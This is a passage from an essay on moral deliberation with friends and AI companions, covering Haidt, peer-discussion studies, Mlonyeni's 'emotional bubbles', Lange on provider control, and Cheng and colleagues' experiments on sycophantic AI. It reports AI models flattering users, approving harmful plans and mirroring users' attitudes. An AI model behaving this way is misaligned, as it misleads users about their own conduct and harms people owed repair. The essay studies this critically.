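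Someone's reasons can still affect other people. Haidt thinks that when I explain my judgment to you, I persuade you mainly by triggering a new intuition, for example by getting you to picture the friend alone with forty boxes. Your judgment may also shift simply because you know mine. In Haidt's example, a friend tells you how badly Robert has treated her. Unless Robert is also your friend, you will probably take her side without thinking about what reasons he might have had.

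Haidt thinks people can change their own minds in private in two ways, but he expects both to be less common. They may reason their way to a conclusion that overrides an intuition, mostly when the intuition is weak. They may also imagine themselves in another person's place and form a new intuition that competes with the old one. Otherwise, he thinks, people reason in private like a lawyer defending a client, looking for arguments that support the view they already hold. In one study he cites, students with strong opinions about the death penalty uncritically accepted evidence for their own side and scrutinised evidence against it.

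The model helps explain how other people can both correct and mislead us. In an experiment Haidt cites, people expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew, and their own views shifted towards the partner's before the conversation began. Friends press each other to agree, whether or not agreement is justified. A partner has to resist this pressure in order to object, and adds to it by agreeing.

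Haidt presents the model as a proposal and takes much of his evidence from research on other kinds of judgment. The studies he cites show that each kind of influence exists. They don't measure how often people change their moral views through conversation or by reflecting alone.

Rationalists think Haidt leaves too little to solitary reflection. Fine's *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* disputes his view that private reasoning is biased and comes after the judgment. Rationalists also argue that his best examples are unusual. The story about the siblings was designed to leave people with nothing to reason about, because nobody in it gets hurt. Ordinary quarrels involve facts that can change a verdict. For example, someone angry about a broken promise may remember, alone and unprompted, that they did the same thing to a colleague.

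Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who believed that life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while those who believed that it begins later generally didn't. The researchers took this to show that factual beliefs shape moral judgments. Jonathan Haidt replies that people who feel abortion is wrong may adopt the belief that supports the feeling. The correlation fits both explanations, and each could be true of some people.

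Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist whose rationalist theory Haidt attacks, thought that people grow morally by learning to take other people's perspectives. Haidt accepts that they can do this alone, through a kind of inner dialogue, but they then have to supply both sides. The person who cancelled can imagine the friend's morning, but won't imagine that the friend had turned down another offer of help if they never knew about it. Reflection can correct a judgment by using what a person already knows and is willing to consider, so it works best when the problem is inconsistency and worst when the person is missing something only the other person could have told them.

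Haidt also says explicitly that his claim describes how people judge, not how they ought to. Even if most people rarely reason well alone, they could still have good grounds to try.

### What happens when peers argue

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children learn to reason about morality mainly with other children, because they tend to defer to adults. Researchers who tested this idea needed a way to tell a good discussion from two people taking turns stating their opinions. In *The Role of Transactive Discussion in Moral Development*, Marvin Berkowitz describes spending six years searching thousands of pages of transcripts for what makes a discussion promote moral development. He and his colleagues concentrated on "transacts", remarks that extend the other speaker's reasoning, question it or find a flaw in it.

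Suppose two children are discussing the broken promise, and one says it was fine to cancel because the person was tired. If the other replies, "Then nobody would have to keep a promise when they're tired," that is a transact, because the first child now has to defend the reason, limit it or give it up. "I think it was mean" isn't a transact, because it doesn't address the reason.

In *Transactive Discussions With Peers and Adults*, Kruger and Tomasello (1986) paired 48 girls aged 7 and 11 with either another girl of the same age or their mother, and asked each pair to discuss moral dilemmas. Girls talking to another girl used transacts in a larger share of their turns than girls talking to their mothers.

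Kruger (1992), in *The effect of peer and adult-child transactive discussions on moral reasoning*, then tested whether this affected the children's reasoning. Kruger again studied 48 girls, averaging 8.6 years old, and paired each with a girl her own age or with her mother. The pairs discussed two dilemmas and tried to reach a consensus, and Kruger measured each girl's moral reasoning before and after. The girls who had talked to a peer reasoned at a significantly more sophisticated level afterwards than those who had talked to their mothers. They had also used more active transacts, and girls whose discussions featured more of these tended to reason better afterwards, whichever partner they had.

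The mothers presumably knew more about morality than the eight-year-olds did, so a partner's knowledge can't have mattered most. Kruger's explanation is that the girls did more of the reasoning themselves with a peer. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation, and girls who already reasoned well may have been more active in discussion. The study was also small and tested only girls' reasoning, so the result may not hold for boys or adults.

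Haidt would also object that Kruger measured moral reasoning, which Haidt thinks people mostly use to justify judgments they have already made. The girls might have become better at arguing without becoming fairer to their friends. Within moral education, Ilten-Gee and Nucci argue in *From Peer Discourse to Critical Moral Perspectives* (2018) that high-level reasoning isn't an adequate goal for classroom discussion. Following the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, they regard dialogue as fundamental to becoming open to change. Someone could cleverly rework a partner's arguments with no intention of changing their own mind.

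### Four conditions for good joint deliberation

These accounts suggest that people deliberate well together when each has an independent viewpoint, is ready to object, can be moved, and is answerable to the other. None of the writers gives this list, and some would dispute parts of it.

A partner's viewpoint is independent if they haven't simply adopted it from the other person. In Aristotle's account, a friend needs an independent viewpoint to point out a flaw, and in Cocking and Kennett's, a friend needs one to offer an interpretation that the other person lacked. Haidt's work also supports this requirement, since he thinks people seldom question their own intuitions unaided. The requirement is in some tension with the idea of a shared outlook in Helm and in Sherman's reading of Aristotle, because two friends who agreed about everything would have little basis for correcting each other.

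Deliberation also requires a readiness to object, since a different view is of little use if the partner keeps quiet about it. The most direct experimental support for this comes from research on transacts, although transacts include building on a partner's reasoning as well as criticising it. Haidt also values partners who can challenge each other's arguments. The philosopher Jennifer Whiting thinks that caring about a friend involves a commitment to remind them of what really matters when they are going astray.

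Partners have the capacity to be moved when each partner's feelings and judgments could change because of what the other says or feels. Helm's joint pattern of emotions and the mutual influence that Cocking and Kennett describe both depend on this capacity, and Ilten-Gee and Nucci make it central to dialogue. Gilbert's account gives less support for its importance, because it allows people to maintain a shared value without their own feelings or judgments changing.

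Answerability means that each partner can demand an explanation from the other and is liable to rebuke. The idea comes mainly from Gilbert. Helm offers some indirect support, since people who care about something jointly have reason to expect certain feelings and actions from each other. The experiments don't test answerability, because they measured how children talked and reasoned about dilemmas, not whether they kept commitments to each other. It therefore depends on philosophical argument more than the other three conditions do. The strangers on an advice forum show why it might matter. They have their own viewpoints and seldom hesitate to object, and a few may change their minds. But if they tell someone to end a friendship and the advice turns out badly, that person has no claim on them, and most of them will never hear about it.

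## Can a companion that mirrors its user take part in joint moral deliberation?

A companion that had learned all its opinions from its user would bring no independent viewpoint to a moral discussion. The philosopher Mlonyeni argues in *Personal AI, deception, and the problem of emotional bubbles* (AI and Society) that such a companion undermines joint moral deliberation while seeming to take part in it.

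Mlonyeni's argument is about Personal AI, which tailors itself to one user and learns to mirror that user's emotional language and attitudes, expressing them back as if they were its own. Other AI companions play a narrow role, such as friend or carer, and give responses that their designers settled in advance.

Suppose the person who cancelled on a friend has complained to a companion for months that people expect too much of them. When they describe the quarrel, the companion replies, "It makes me so angry how much everyone expects of you." It seems to the user that somebody else has looked at the situation and become angry too, but the companion is repeating the anger in the user's own earlier complaints. Mlonyeni calls this an emotional bubble, the false impression that someone else has validated one's emotions.

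### The argument step by step

With the links between its claims filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A Personal AI learns its user's emotional attitudes and expresses them as its own.
2. When it agrees with the user, the user seems to have someone else's support, but that support comes from the user's own attitudes.
3. People share an emotion only if each of them contributes an emotion of their own.
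4. Shared emotions are constitutive of shared values, meaning that sharing certain emotions is part of what it is to share a value.
5. In joint moral deliberation, people try to arrive at values they share.
6. So a user and a Personal AI can't deliberate jointly, although the user may believe that they are doing so.

Mlonyeni assumes the claim about shared emotions, which comes from other philosophers, so the conclusion holds only if they are right. Helm's account of friendship, on which friends' joint cares consist largely of connected emotions, would support that claim. The claim that deliberation aims at shared values is part of the reconstruction, and it is open to doubt because two friends can argue about whether a promise may be broken, learn a good deal from each other, and still disagree.

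Mlonyeni also expects emotional bubbles to stunt people's emotional growth and their ability to form varied relationships, because people inside one don't encounter attitudes that differ from their own. This prediction is about effects over months or years, whereas the argument about deliberation, if it works, applies to a single conversation.

### Having emotions and having one's own

Mlonyeni accuses Personal AI of deceiving users in two ways. Like other companions, it seems to have emotions when it has none. Its attitudes also seem to be its own, but they are reflections of the user.

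A companion can deceive its user in one of these ways without the other. One companion might really feel anger but catch all of it from its user. It would be honest about having feelings, but the user would learn nothing new from its anger. Another might feel nothing but base its opinions about broken promises on a careful study of how thousands of people have judged them. If it said "I'm disappointed in you", it would be falsely reporting a feeling, but the opinion behind the words would be independent of the user's. Someone who wanted to know whether they owed a friend an apology would do better to ask this second companion.

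Deception about having emotions mainly threatens the value of the companionship, as Mlonyeni says. For deliberation, it matters more where the companion's attitudes come from. Some philosophers would disagree. *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective* (Heesen, 2026) argues that people enter any conversation expecting the other party to be truthful, in the sense of meaning what they say. In Heesen's view, companions exploit this expectation and can't meet it, because they have no inner life and only calculate the most probable answer. If so, no companion could be a sincere partner, whether it mirrored its user or not. But people are right to pay attention to a smoke alarm, which isn't sincere either. A companion's insincere reply can also be informative if it depends on what the user did and not just on what the user already feels about it.

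### How emotional bubbles differ from echo chambers

The word "bubble" recalls the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* describes an epistemic bubble as a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every exciting development in opera but might miss that his country was sliding into fascism.

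An echo chamber also keeps out other voices, but by discrediting them. Its members trust one another highly and have been taught to regard outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest. Nguyen thinks this makes echo chambers much harder to escape. Someone in an epistemic bubble may change their mind as soon as they hear the missing argument, whereas someone in an echo chamber already has a reason to dismiss it. A leader can even strengthen followers' trust by predicting what critics will say, because the leader is proved right when the critics say it.

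An emotional bubble, like an epistemic bubble, lacks other people's reactions. But it also contains a companion that seems to be another person and isn't, so the user counts its agreement as a second person's support when it only mirrors their own view. The professors of aesthetics are at least separate people who came to love opera in their own ways.

Such a bubble might burst easily. The person who cancelled could call the friend, hear what the day had been like, and see the matter differently within minutes. But this only works if the friend hears the user's side, and nobody else can contradict a companion about things the user tells only to it.

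An emotional bubble could also become something like an echo chamber. "A real friend would understand" already casts some doubt on the friend. If the companion added, "She'll probably call you selfish, because that's how she keeps people in line," the user would have a reason to discount the complaint before hearing it. If the friend then did call them selfish, the companion would seem perceptive. Mlonyeni's definition doesn't require this, since a companion can mirror its user without criticising anyone. But if the user already resents the friend, a mirroring companion could return that resentment.

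Morality may be especially prone to this problem. Nguyen suggests it might be a "cognitive island", a subject on which no empirical test can show whether a supposed expert is one. People can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but they have to judge a moral adviser partly by their own moral sense, so an adviser who shares their mistakes will seem wise to them. Nguyen thinks well-meaning people can build a personal echo chamber this way.

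### What a companion's agreement is worth

Agreement is often a good reason to become more confident. If two people add up a restaurant bill separately and get the same total, the total is probably right. But a second opinion that only repeats the first adds no evidence. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads a stack of identical newspapers and treats each copy as further evidence for the headline. He calls this error bootstrapped corroboration.

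Numbers make it clearer what an opinion has to add. Suppose the person who cancelled thinks there is a 50% chance that they acted rightly, and asks a friend who wasn't involved. This friend agrees with people in 80% of the cases where they are right and in 30% of the cases where they are wrong. If the friend agrees, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the user acted rightly:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

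Now suppose that the user asks a companion that agrees with people 95% of the time whether they are right or wrong:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 50%

The companion's agreement leaves the user exactly where they started. What counts is the difference between how often an adviser agrees with people who are right and how often the same adviser agrees with people who are wrong. This table applies the same calculation to four imaginary advisers, always starting from 50%:

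| Adviser | Agrees when user is right | Agrees when user is wrong | Chance user is right after agreement | Chance user is right after objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid friend | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Flattering friend | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Mirroring companion | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Agreeable companion with some judgment | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |

The last row describes a companion that nearly always agrees but is slightly more likely to object when the user is wrong. Its agreement is almost no evidence that the user acted rightly, but its rare objections deserve to be taken seriously because an objection lowers the chance that the user acted rightly from 50% to 25%.

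The danger is that users will treat a mirroring companion's agreement as if it came from a candid friend. If a candid friend agrees 80% of the time when the user is right and 30% of the time when the user is wrong, each such agreement from a new, independent person multiplies the odds that the user is right by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. A user who began 50% confident, talked to the companion on three evenings and counted each reassurance as a new opinion of this kind would end up about 95% confident, even though the conversations gave them no grounds for changing their confidence at all.

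Some users do seem to reason this way. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of companion users, describes a participant who told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. The companion replied that backing away "isn't weakness" but a smart way of protecting herself. She came to trust it more and to ask for its judgment more often. Another participant said she turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to agree. It is sensible to seek comfort from someone who is sure to agree, but there is nothing to learn from their agreement.

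The calculation treats agreement only as a second opinion, but companions also offer reasons, and a good reason is just as good when it comes from a companion that mirrors its user. If the companion pointed out that the friend had said the day before that there were plenty of helpers, the user could check the message and find that the point was sound. However, such a companion will tend to find reasons for one side only, so the user would still need to look for reasons on the other side.

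### Users know they are talking to software

An obvious reply to Mlonyeni is that hardly any Replika users think they are talking to a person, so it is hard to see how the app deceives them.

Knowing that a companion is software protects people against believing that it has feelings, but they may still not know where its opinions come from. They can therefore take its verdict for an impartial assessment, perhaps more impartial than a friend's. Nguyen, drawing on Boaz Miller and Isaac Record, makes a similar point about personalised search results. Even people who know that an algorithm filters what they see usually don't know how it does so, which makes it hard to correct for the filter.

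Users can also know something about an AI without feeling or acting accordingly. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, describes a user who understood that the chatbot was artificial but still felt so responsible towards it that an offline relationship seemed like a possible betrayal. A participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) had become more confident since opening up to an AI companion. The participant recognised that AI is "so prone to give" affirmation, but couldn't say how much of the confidence came from that and how much from working through real problems. These individual accounts can't show how common the experience is. Experiments have also found that labelling advice as AI-generated did not weaken its effect.

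The objection does count against using the word "deception". The philosopher Emilia Kaczmarek agrees with fellow philosopher John Danaher that the word should be reserved for technology that clearly violates social norms. Kaczmarek's *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked* gives as examples a chatbot that passes for a human on a dating app and one that fakes affection to sell a premium subscription. An openly artificial companion that merely simulates warmth deceives people in a much weaker sense. Mlonyeni could accept this and keep most of the argument, because a user can have a false impression without anyone having deceived them.

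Users who feel understood by an AI companion may have deceived themselves. Kaczmarek's article *Self‐Deception in Human–AI Emotional Relations* imagines a man who knows his AI girlfriend is a chatbot, yet looks up from a conversation with her and says, "Finally, I'm being understood." Kaczmarek describes him as deceiving himself if his desire to be understood has biased his beliefs. Serwis Naukowy UW's *Romance with an illusion* (2025), a University of Warsaw account of Kaczmarek's work, notes that some users may instead be knowingly engaging with a fiction, as in role-play, and that nobody yet knows how many.

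Kaczmarek argues that people have a prima facie duty, one that other considerations can outweigh, to try not to be wrong about themselves and the world. She bases it partly on the claim that false beliefs lead people to neglect other duties, and partly on the value of being honest with oneself for its own sake. She judges relationships with artificial companions much less harshly than the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who considers them morally deplorable because they rest on an illusion. In her view, a person may reasonably tell themselves not to settle for a simulation, but this doesn't entitle them to say the same to a lonely stranger whom it makes happy. How far someone is to blame for deceiving themselves depends on their emotional and cognitive abilities, their reasons, and the consequences.

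Kaczmarek mainly discusses harmless self-deception, but the consequences are worse when someone asks a companion who was in the wrong. The man with the AI girlfriend may be mistaken only about whether he is understood. If the person who cancelled persuades themselves that an impartial judge has cleared them, the friend may never get an apology. A user could avoid the self-deception by treating the companion as a fiction, but would then have to treat its verdict as part of the fiction too.

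### Human friends flatter as well

Friends often take each other's side without hearing the opposing one, as in Haidt's example of the friend mistreated by Robert. They also tend to be alike. Nguyen says of social media contacts that "Friends make for good parties, but poor information networks." In his example, someone who believes in the Paleo diet chooses trusted peers because they believe in it too. Their agreement should count for little, even if each of them reached the belief independently.

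This objection is largely correct about evidence. In the table, the flattering friend's agreement raises the user's confidence only from 50% to 60%, and a more devoted friend's agreement might hardly raise it. If all of a person's friends excuse everything, a companion's second opinion would be almost as useful as theirs.

A flattering friend's attitudes are still usually their own. Someone who always takes my side against other people will probably stop when I cancel on them. They may also have a different weakness from mine, and excuse my lateness but be appalled by my stinginess. People can often tell how loyal a friend is from how the friend talks about others, and discount the friend's support accordingly. A companion that had learned its attitudes from the user would be lenient about exactly the same things as the user, who would have no independent evidence of its character.

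### Real companions don't only mirror

Mlonyeni's argument is easiest to accept for a companion whose attitudes come entirely from its user, but current systems also pick up attitudes from their training that the user never expressed. Wang and Koch found that newer models usually keep their own rating of a moral dilemma when the user's opinion is far from it, and a user who proposed something cruel would probably meet resistance.

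Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, describes how the provider, the company that runs the companion, also shapes its character by choosing its tone, its style of engagement and the limits on what it will discuss. Users often choose a name and a personality, but only within the range the provider allows.

If this is right, Mlonyeni's first premise is false, or at least exaggerated, for most existing products. That weakens the conclusion, but the problem remains, because a companion might still mirror its user on some questions. Since models' answers shift most readily toward opinions close to those they already express, mirroring may be strongest in ordinary quarrels, where users want only a slightly kinder verdict and are least likely to notice the mirroring.

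When a partly mirroring companion agrees with its user, the user can't easily tell whether it is drawing on its training or on what they told it last week. This problem wouldn't arise with a pure mirror. The user could test the companion by starting a new conversation without the stored memories, telling the story from the friend's side, and seeing whether it sympathises just as much.

A companion's attitudes from training can count to some extent as a second opinion, even though it didn't work them out for itself. Nguyen allows that agreement can carry weight when people have adopted a belief from others they had good reason to trust. His example is a scientist who accepts climate change on the word of specialists. A model trained on careful human judgments about promises might deserve some trust on similar grounds. How much would depend on the quality of those judgments, and on whether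 later training had taught the model to set those judgments aside when the user seemed unhappy.

### If shared values don't need shared emotions

The most contested premise is that sharing a value includes sharing emotions. On Gilbert's account, a joint commitment is enough, so a companion's lack of its own emotions wouldn't by itself rule out shared values.

Gilbert's account doesn't clearly allow for joint deliberation with a companion, though, because a joint commitment requires two parties who can each commit themselves and hold the other to it. A companion can produce the sentence "Let's both agree to keep our promises", but it is doubtful whether saying this commits the companion to anything, or whether it could really demand that the user keep to the agreement.

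Even someone who rejects the emotional premise and sets aside the whole question of shared values can accept a weaker argument:

1. Other people help us reflect partly because their reactions don't derive from our own attitudes, so their agreement can support our judgment and their objections can correct it.
2. To the extent that a companion's reactions do derive from its user's attitudes, they can do neither.
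3. Users often take these reactions for an independent opinion.
4. So a mirroring companion will tend to make its users more confident without giving them any better grounds.

This argument doesn't depend on whether companions have emotions. On this argument, a companion that mirrors its user less does less of the damage, and one that didn't mirror at all would do none. But the argument no longer shows that joint deliberation with a companion is impossible, only that conversation with one that mirrors its user is a poor substitute. Its third step is also a claim about how people behave, which philosophers can't settle by themselves.

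The weaker argument also leaves room for a benefit. One participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* said that the companion had the effect of "sharpening my world views" because it helped them put their feelings about identity and ethics into words. A diary can do this too, even though it never objects. But clarifying a view doesn't necessarily improve it, and a companion, unlike a diary, can also endorse the view by replying "I feel exactly the same way."

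### Could a companion be a friend?

Some philosophers think AI companions can be real friends, which might suggest that they can also reflect with people as friends do. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, define friendship as a relationship in which a clear majority of interactions are rewarding and both parties have positive intentions towards each other. They reject the Aristotelian standard because few people are virtuous enough to meet it. Two children who simply enjoy playing together are friends, and so are many adults.

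Munn and Weijers's definition doesn't require any particular feelings. For them, wishing someone well means treating that person's good as a goal, and programmers could give an AI such a goal. They think we might even be more certain of its intentions than of a human friend's, since we can't look inside another person's mind. They answer the objection that people and AI systems are too unequal by arguing that friendships between people with and without severe intellectual disabilities are also unequal, but no less valuable. They also point out that Replika users report feeling bad about resetting their companions, and that some have paid for theirs for years, presumably because they find the conversations rewarding.

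Munn and Weijers disagree with Mlonyeni most sharply about matching. Critics of AI friendship say that an AI has no values or emotions of its own. Munn and Weijers answer that an AI can be programmed with values and emotional responses that match the user's, or can learn them, and that this produces a match more reliably than human friendship does. Mlonyeni objects to almost exactly this matching. Both views could be right, because a perfect match might make an AI pleasant company but leave no point in discussing moral questions with it.

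Their definition also excludes a con artist who befriends someone to exploit them, even if the con artist becomes fond of them. It might also exclude a companion whose developer trained it mainly to keep people subscribing. Whether a product counts as a friend would then depend on what its developer optimised it for, which users can rarely know.

Danaher reaches a similar conclusion about robot friendship through ethical behaviourism, roughly the view that we should decide how to treat a being by how it behaves, since behaviour is also our only evidence about other people. On this view, if a robot consistently acted as a friend does, it would be unreasonable to demand proof of inner states as well. This is a serious answer to the charge that companions only pretend to have emotions. It is much less useful for defending a companion that mirrors its user, because mirroring is itself a behaviour.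 Someone who sided with me against my sister on Monday and with her against me on Tuesday, each time with complete conviction, would not be behaving like a friend.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that a user can't be a friend to a chatbot. They also accept the more common criticism that a chatbot can't care about its user. Being someone's friend means caring about their good for their own sake. Living things have needs and can fare well or badly, but software, they argue, has no good of its own to care about.

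This lets them answer people who defend one-sided friendship. The roboticist Kate Darling compares robots to pets and argues that we can care for something that doesn't care back. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker describes a kind of "e-friendship" in which only one side feels affection. Lott and Hasselberger's argument applies even to one-sided care, because a dog can be hungry or frightened and a chatbot, on their view, can't. Users who feel bad about resetting a Replika would be sincere but mistaken about what they were harming. Anyone who thinks AI systems have interests, or soon might, will reject this premise.

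A companion needn't be a friend to take part in moral deliberation, since people can deliberate well with a colleague or a stranger on a train. But Lott and Hasselberger's point still matters when the deliberation is about a quarrel. When the user and the friend discuss the broken promise, the friend's spoiled day is part of what they are discussing. The companion has no spoiled day, and on Lott and Hasselberger's view it couldn't have one. It can describe what the friend may have gone through, but the user can't learn from it what it is like to be let down by the user.

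### A relationship that the provider can rewrite

Lange thinks both sides of this debate have overlooked the company that provides the companion. They ask whether the user and the companion could be friends, as if only two parties were involved. The company is always a third party, and it can decide how the companion responds, change this without anyone's consent, and shut the companion down.

In February 2023, Luka removed sexual role-play from Replika. People who had talked to the same companion for months found it "cold", "distant" or "a different person". Character.AI tightened its filters during 2023 and 2024, and characters began to avoid subjects they had previously discussed. Lange also cites the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o so flattering. In each case, the company changed the system its users were talking to while the conversation continued under the same name.

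Lange argues that the norms of personal relationships presuppose three conditions. Each party's contributions must originate within the relationship rather than in an outsider's specifications. No outsider may have the power to decide how either party engages. No outsider may be able to replace either party while the relationship formally continues. Human friends meet these conditions even though parents, employers and therapists influence them, because such influence is partial and people can resist it. AI companions fail all three conditions, and Lange concludes that designing them to encourage commitment and trust while the provider holds this power is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong.

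A companion with firm views from its training could offer a useful second opinion, because it wouldn't simply repeat what the user thought. It would be independent of the user but still entirely dependent on the provider. Reducing sycophancy would therefore answer the weaker version of Mlonyeni's argument but not Lange's, and Lange says explicitly that better behaviour can't solve the problem.

Dependence on the provider matters most for answerability. Suppose the user and a candid companion have agreed, after several difficult conversations, that the user must stop cancelling on people. The provider then updates the companion, and the next time the user cancels, it tells them to be kinder to themselves. If a friend had changed their advice like this, the user could ask why and expect an explanation. The companion can generate an explanation, but it didn't decide to change, and the people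 who did aren't in the conversation. Lange describes this as an interaction that draws commitment from the user although no agent within it has the matching obligations.

A companion that only mirrors its user can't take part in joint moral deliberation, because it adds no second viewpoint. One with firmer views could contribute a great deal by objecting to bad excuses and changing its assessment when the user had a good one. It would have an independent viewpoint, a readiness to object, and at least some capacity to change its mind, and would lack only answerability. Whether that is enough depends on how much of joint deliberation involves holding each other to account. It may be enough for working out whether an excuse is any good, but not for deciding together what two people owe each other.

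Users could remove the provider's power over the companion by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers, where they could keep the same version for years. But that power would pass to the users, who could rewrite the companion's instructions to stop it from raising objections they dislike.

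## Does agreement from an AI change how people judge their own conduct?

The best-known experiments on whether an AI's approval makes people surer of themselves are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first measured how often eleven models approve of what people have done, then tested the effects of approval in three experiments on 2,405 Americans. People who got approval from an AI rated their conduct as more right than people who got disapproval, by one to two points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise. Nobody got a neutral reply, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from approval rather than disapproval.

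### How often models approve

Cheng and colleagues used three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about doing or planning something harmful, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

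The paper's best-known figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a gap in percentage points. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), it is an average over the advice requests and the Reddit posts. On the advice requests, the human advisers approved in 39% of cases, while the models' approval rates, listed in the appendix to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), average 87%. That is a gap of 48 points, and it means the models approved more than twice as often as people did. On the Reddit posts the gap was 51 points, which can't be expressed as a relative increase because the human approval rate was zero. Scientific American took the 49% figure to mean that a model is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user, but the models would then have approved in only about 58% of the advice requests.

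These approval rates leave out most of the replies. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the replies to the advice requests into open approval, open disapproval, implicit approval and neutral. They counted only the first two kinds, because human annotators often disagreed about the others. Adding up the appendix's counts for all eleven models shows what the rates leave out:

| Who replied to the advice requests | Openly approved | Openly disapproved | Did neither |
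|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| The eleven models together | 25% | 3% | 72% |

Models and people avoided an open verdict about equally often. Models openly approved about twice as often as people, but the most striking difference is that they openly disapproved only about a sixth as often.

On the Reddit posts, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases when limited to a bare verdict, and approved in 56% when they could reply freely. These figures are weaker evidence of flattery than they look, because the forum had judged every poster in the set to be in the wrong. Any disagreement with the forum therefore counted as siding with the user, and a model choosing verdicts at random would have scored 50%. A fairer test would include posters whom the forum had cleared, or present the same quarrel from both sides, as ELEPHANT does.

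The models approved of the harmful statements 47% of the time on average. The rate was 22% for Qwen, 29% for Claude, 57% for GPT-5 and 71% for DeepSeek. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025. Developers have since replaced some of the tested models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the rates may not hold for current products.

### Three experiments on approval and disapproval

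In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. In one, a man spends Christmas at his brother's house and tells relatives that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife has had a miscarriage. His brother's wife finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Forum users had judged that he was in the wrong, while GPT-4o had judged that he wasn't. Participants read either a reply that called him thoughtful or one that called him inconsiderate. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and rated how right they had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

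In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to regard the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Both versions were polite, and neither suggested apologising unless the participant asked about it.

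The table shows how the people who got approval differed from those who got disapproval, in points on the seven-point scales and as a percentage of the disapproval group's average:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
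| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The points are a better guide than the percentages, which depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. If the same answers had been recorded on a scale from 0 to 6, the 62% would have been almost 90%.

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had settled opinions about their own lives or knew facts that the AI didn't. Based on the percentages, willingness to repair averaged about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after approval. Approval made people less inclined to make amends, but they were still willing on average, since both figures are above the middle of the scale.

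The messages that participants wrote give a more concrete measure. After disapproval, 75% of the messages included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after approval. However, participants had been asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which probably prompted some admissions they wouldn't otherwise have made.

In the first experiment, half the replies sounded like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there", and half were neutral in tone. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so a developer couldn't expect to remove the effect of agreement just by making a companion sound more like a machine. But participants read only one paragraph from an unfamiliar chatbot, and warmth might still matter when someone has confided in a companion for a year.

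In the second experiment, half the participants were told that a person had written the reply. They trusted it more and rated it higher than those who believed it came from an AI, but approval affected both groups about equally. So knowing that a companion is software may make users more sceptical of it without making them less likely to adopt its judgment.

### What a neutral reply might have shown

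People who received approval from an AI believed more strongly that they were right, by 25% to 62%, than people who received disapproval. These figures don't show how much approval raised that belief and how much disapproval lowered it. For example, people in the third experiment might have rated themselves at 4.7 without any AI, with approval raising this to 5.2 and disapproval lowering it to 4.2. Or disapproval might have caused almost all of the difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

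Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an approving AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For the neutral AI, they had GPT-4o write an ordinary reply and then used a second pass to remove any validating language. In an experiment with 391 people, the approving AI gave users more confidence and clarity about what to do next than the neutral one did, by about 0.4 standard deviations. In a separate three-week trial, however, people who talked to an approving AI felt no more certain of their views than people who talked to a neutral one, though they felt more certain than people whose AI challenged them.

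This suggests that part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The comparison is only indirect, because feeling certain of a view isn't the same as feeling in the right about a quarrel. If it holds, an approving companion does harm largely by failing to raise an objection a candid friend would have made. The user may end up no surer than before, but misses a chance to reconsider.

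It is also unclear whether the people in the third experiment became worse judges of their own conduct. The researchers chose conflicts in which either side might reasonably be right, and the critical AI condemned everyone regardless of what they had done, so some participants may have felt guilty about things that weren't their fault. The experiment shows that people's judgments of themselves shift towards an AI's verdict, whether it is approving or critical. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that approval makes people misjudge their own conduct, at least for readers who trust the forum's judgment.

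Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that sycophancy is making users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". His claim goes further than the experiments, which measured opinions about one quarrel rather than lasting traits.

### The friend's side of the story

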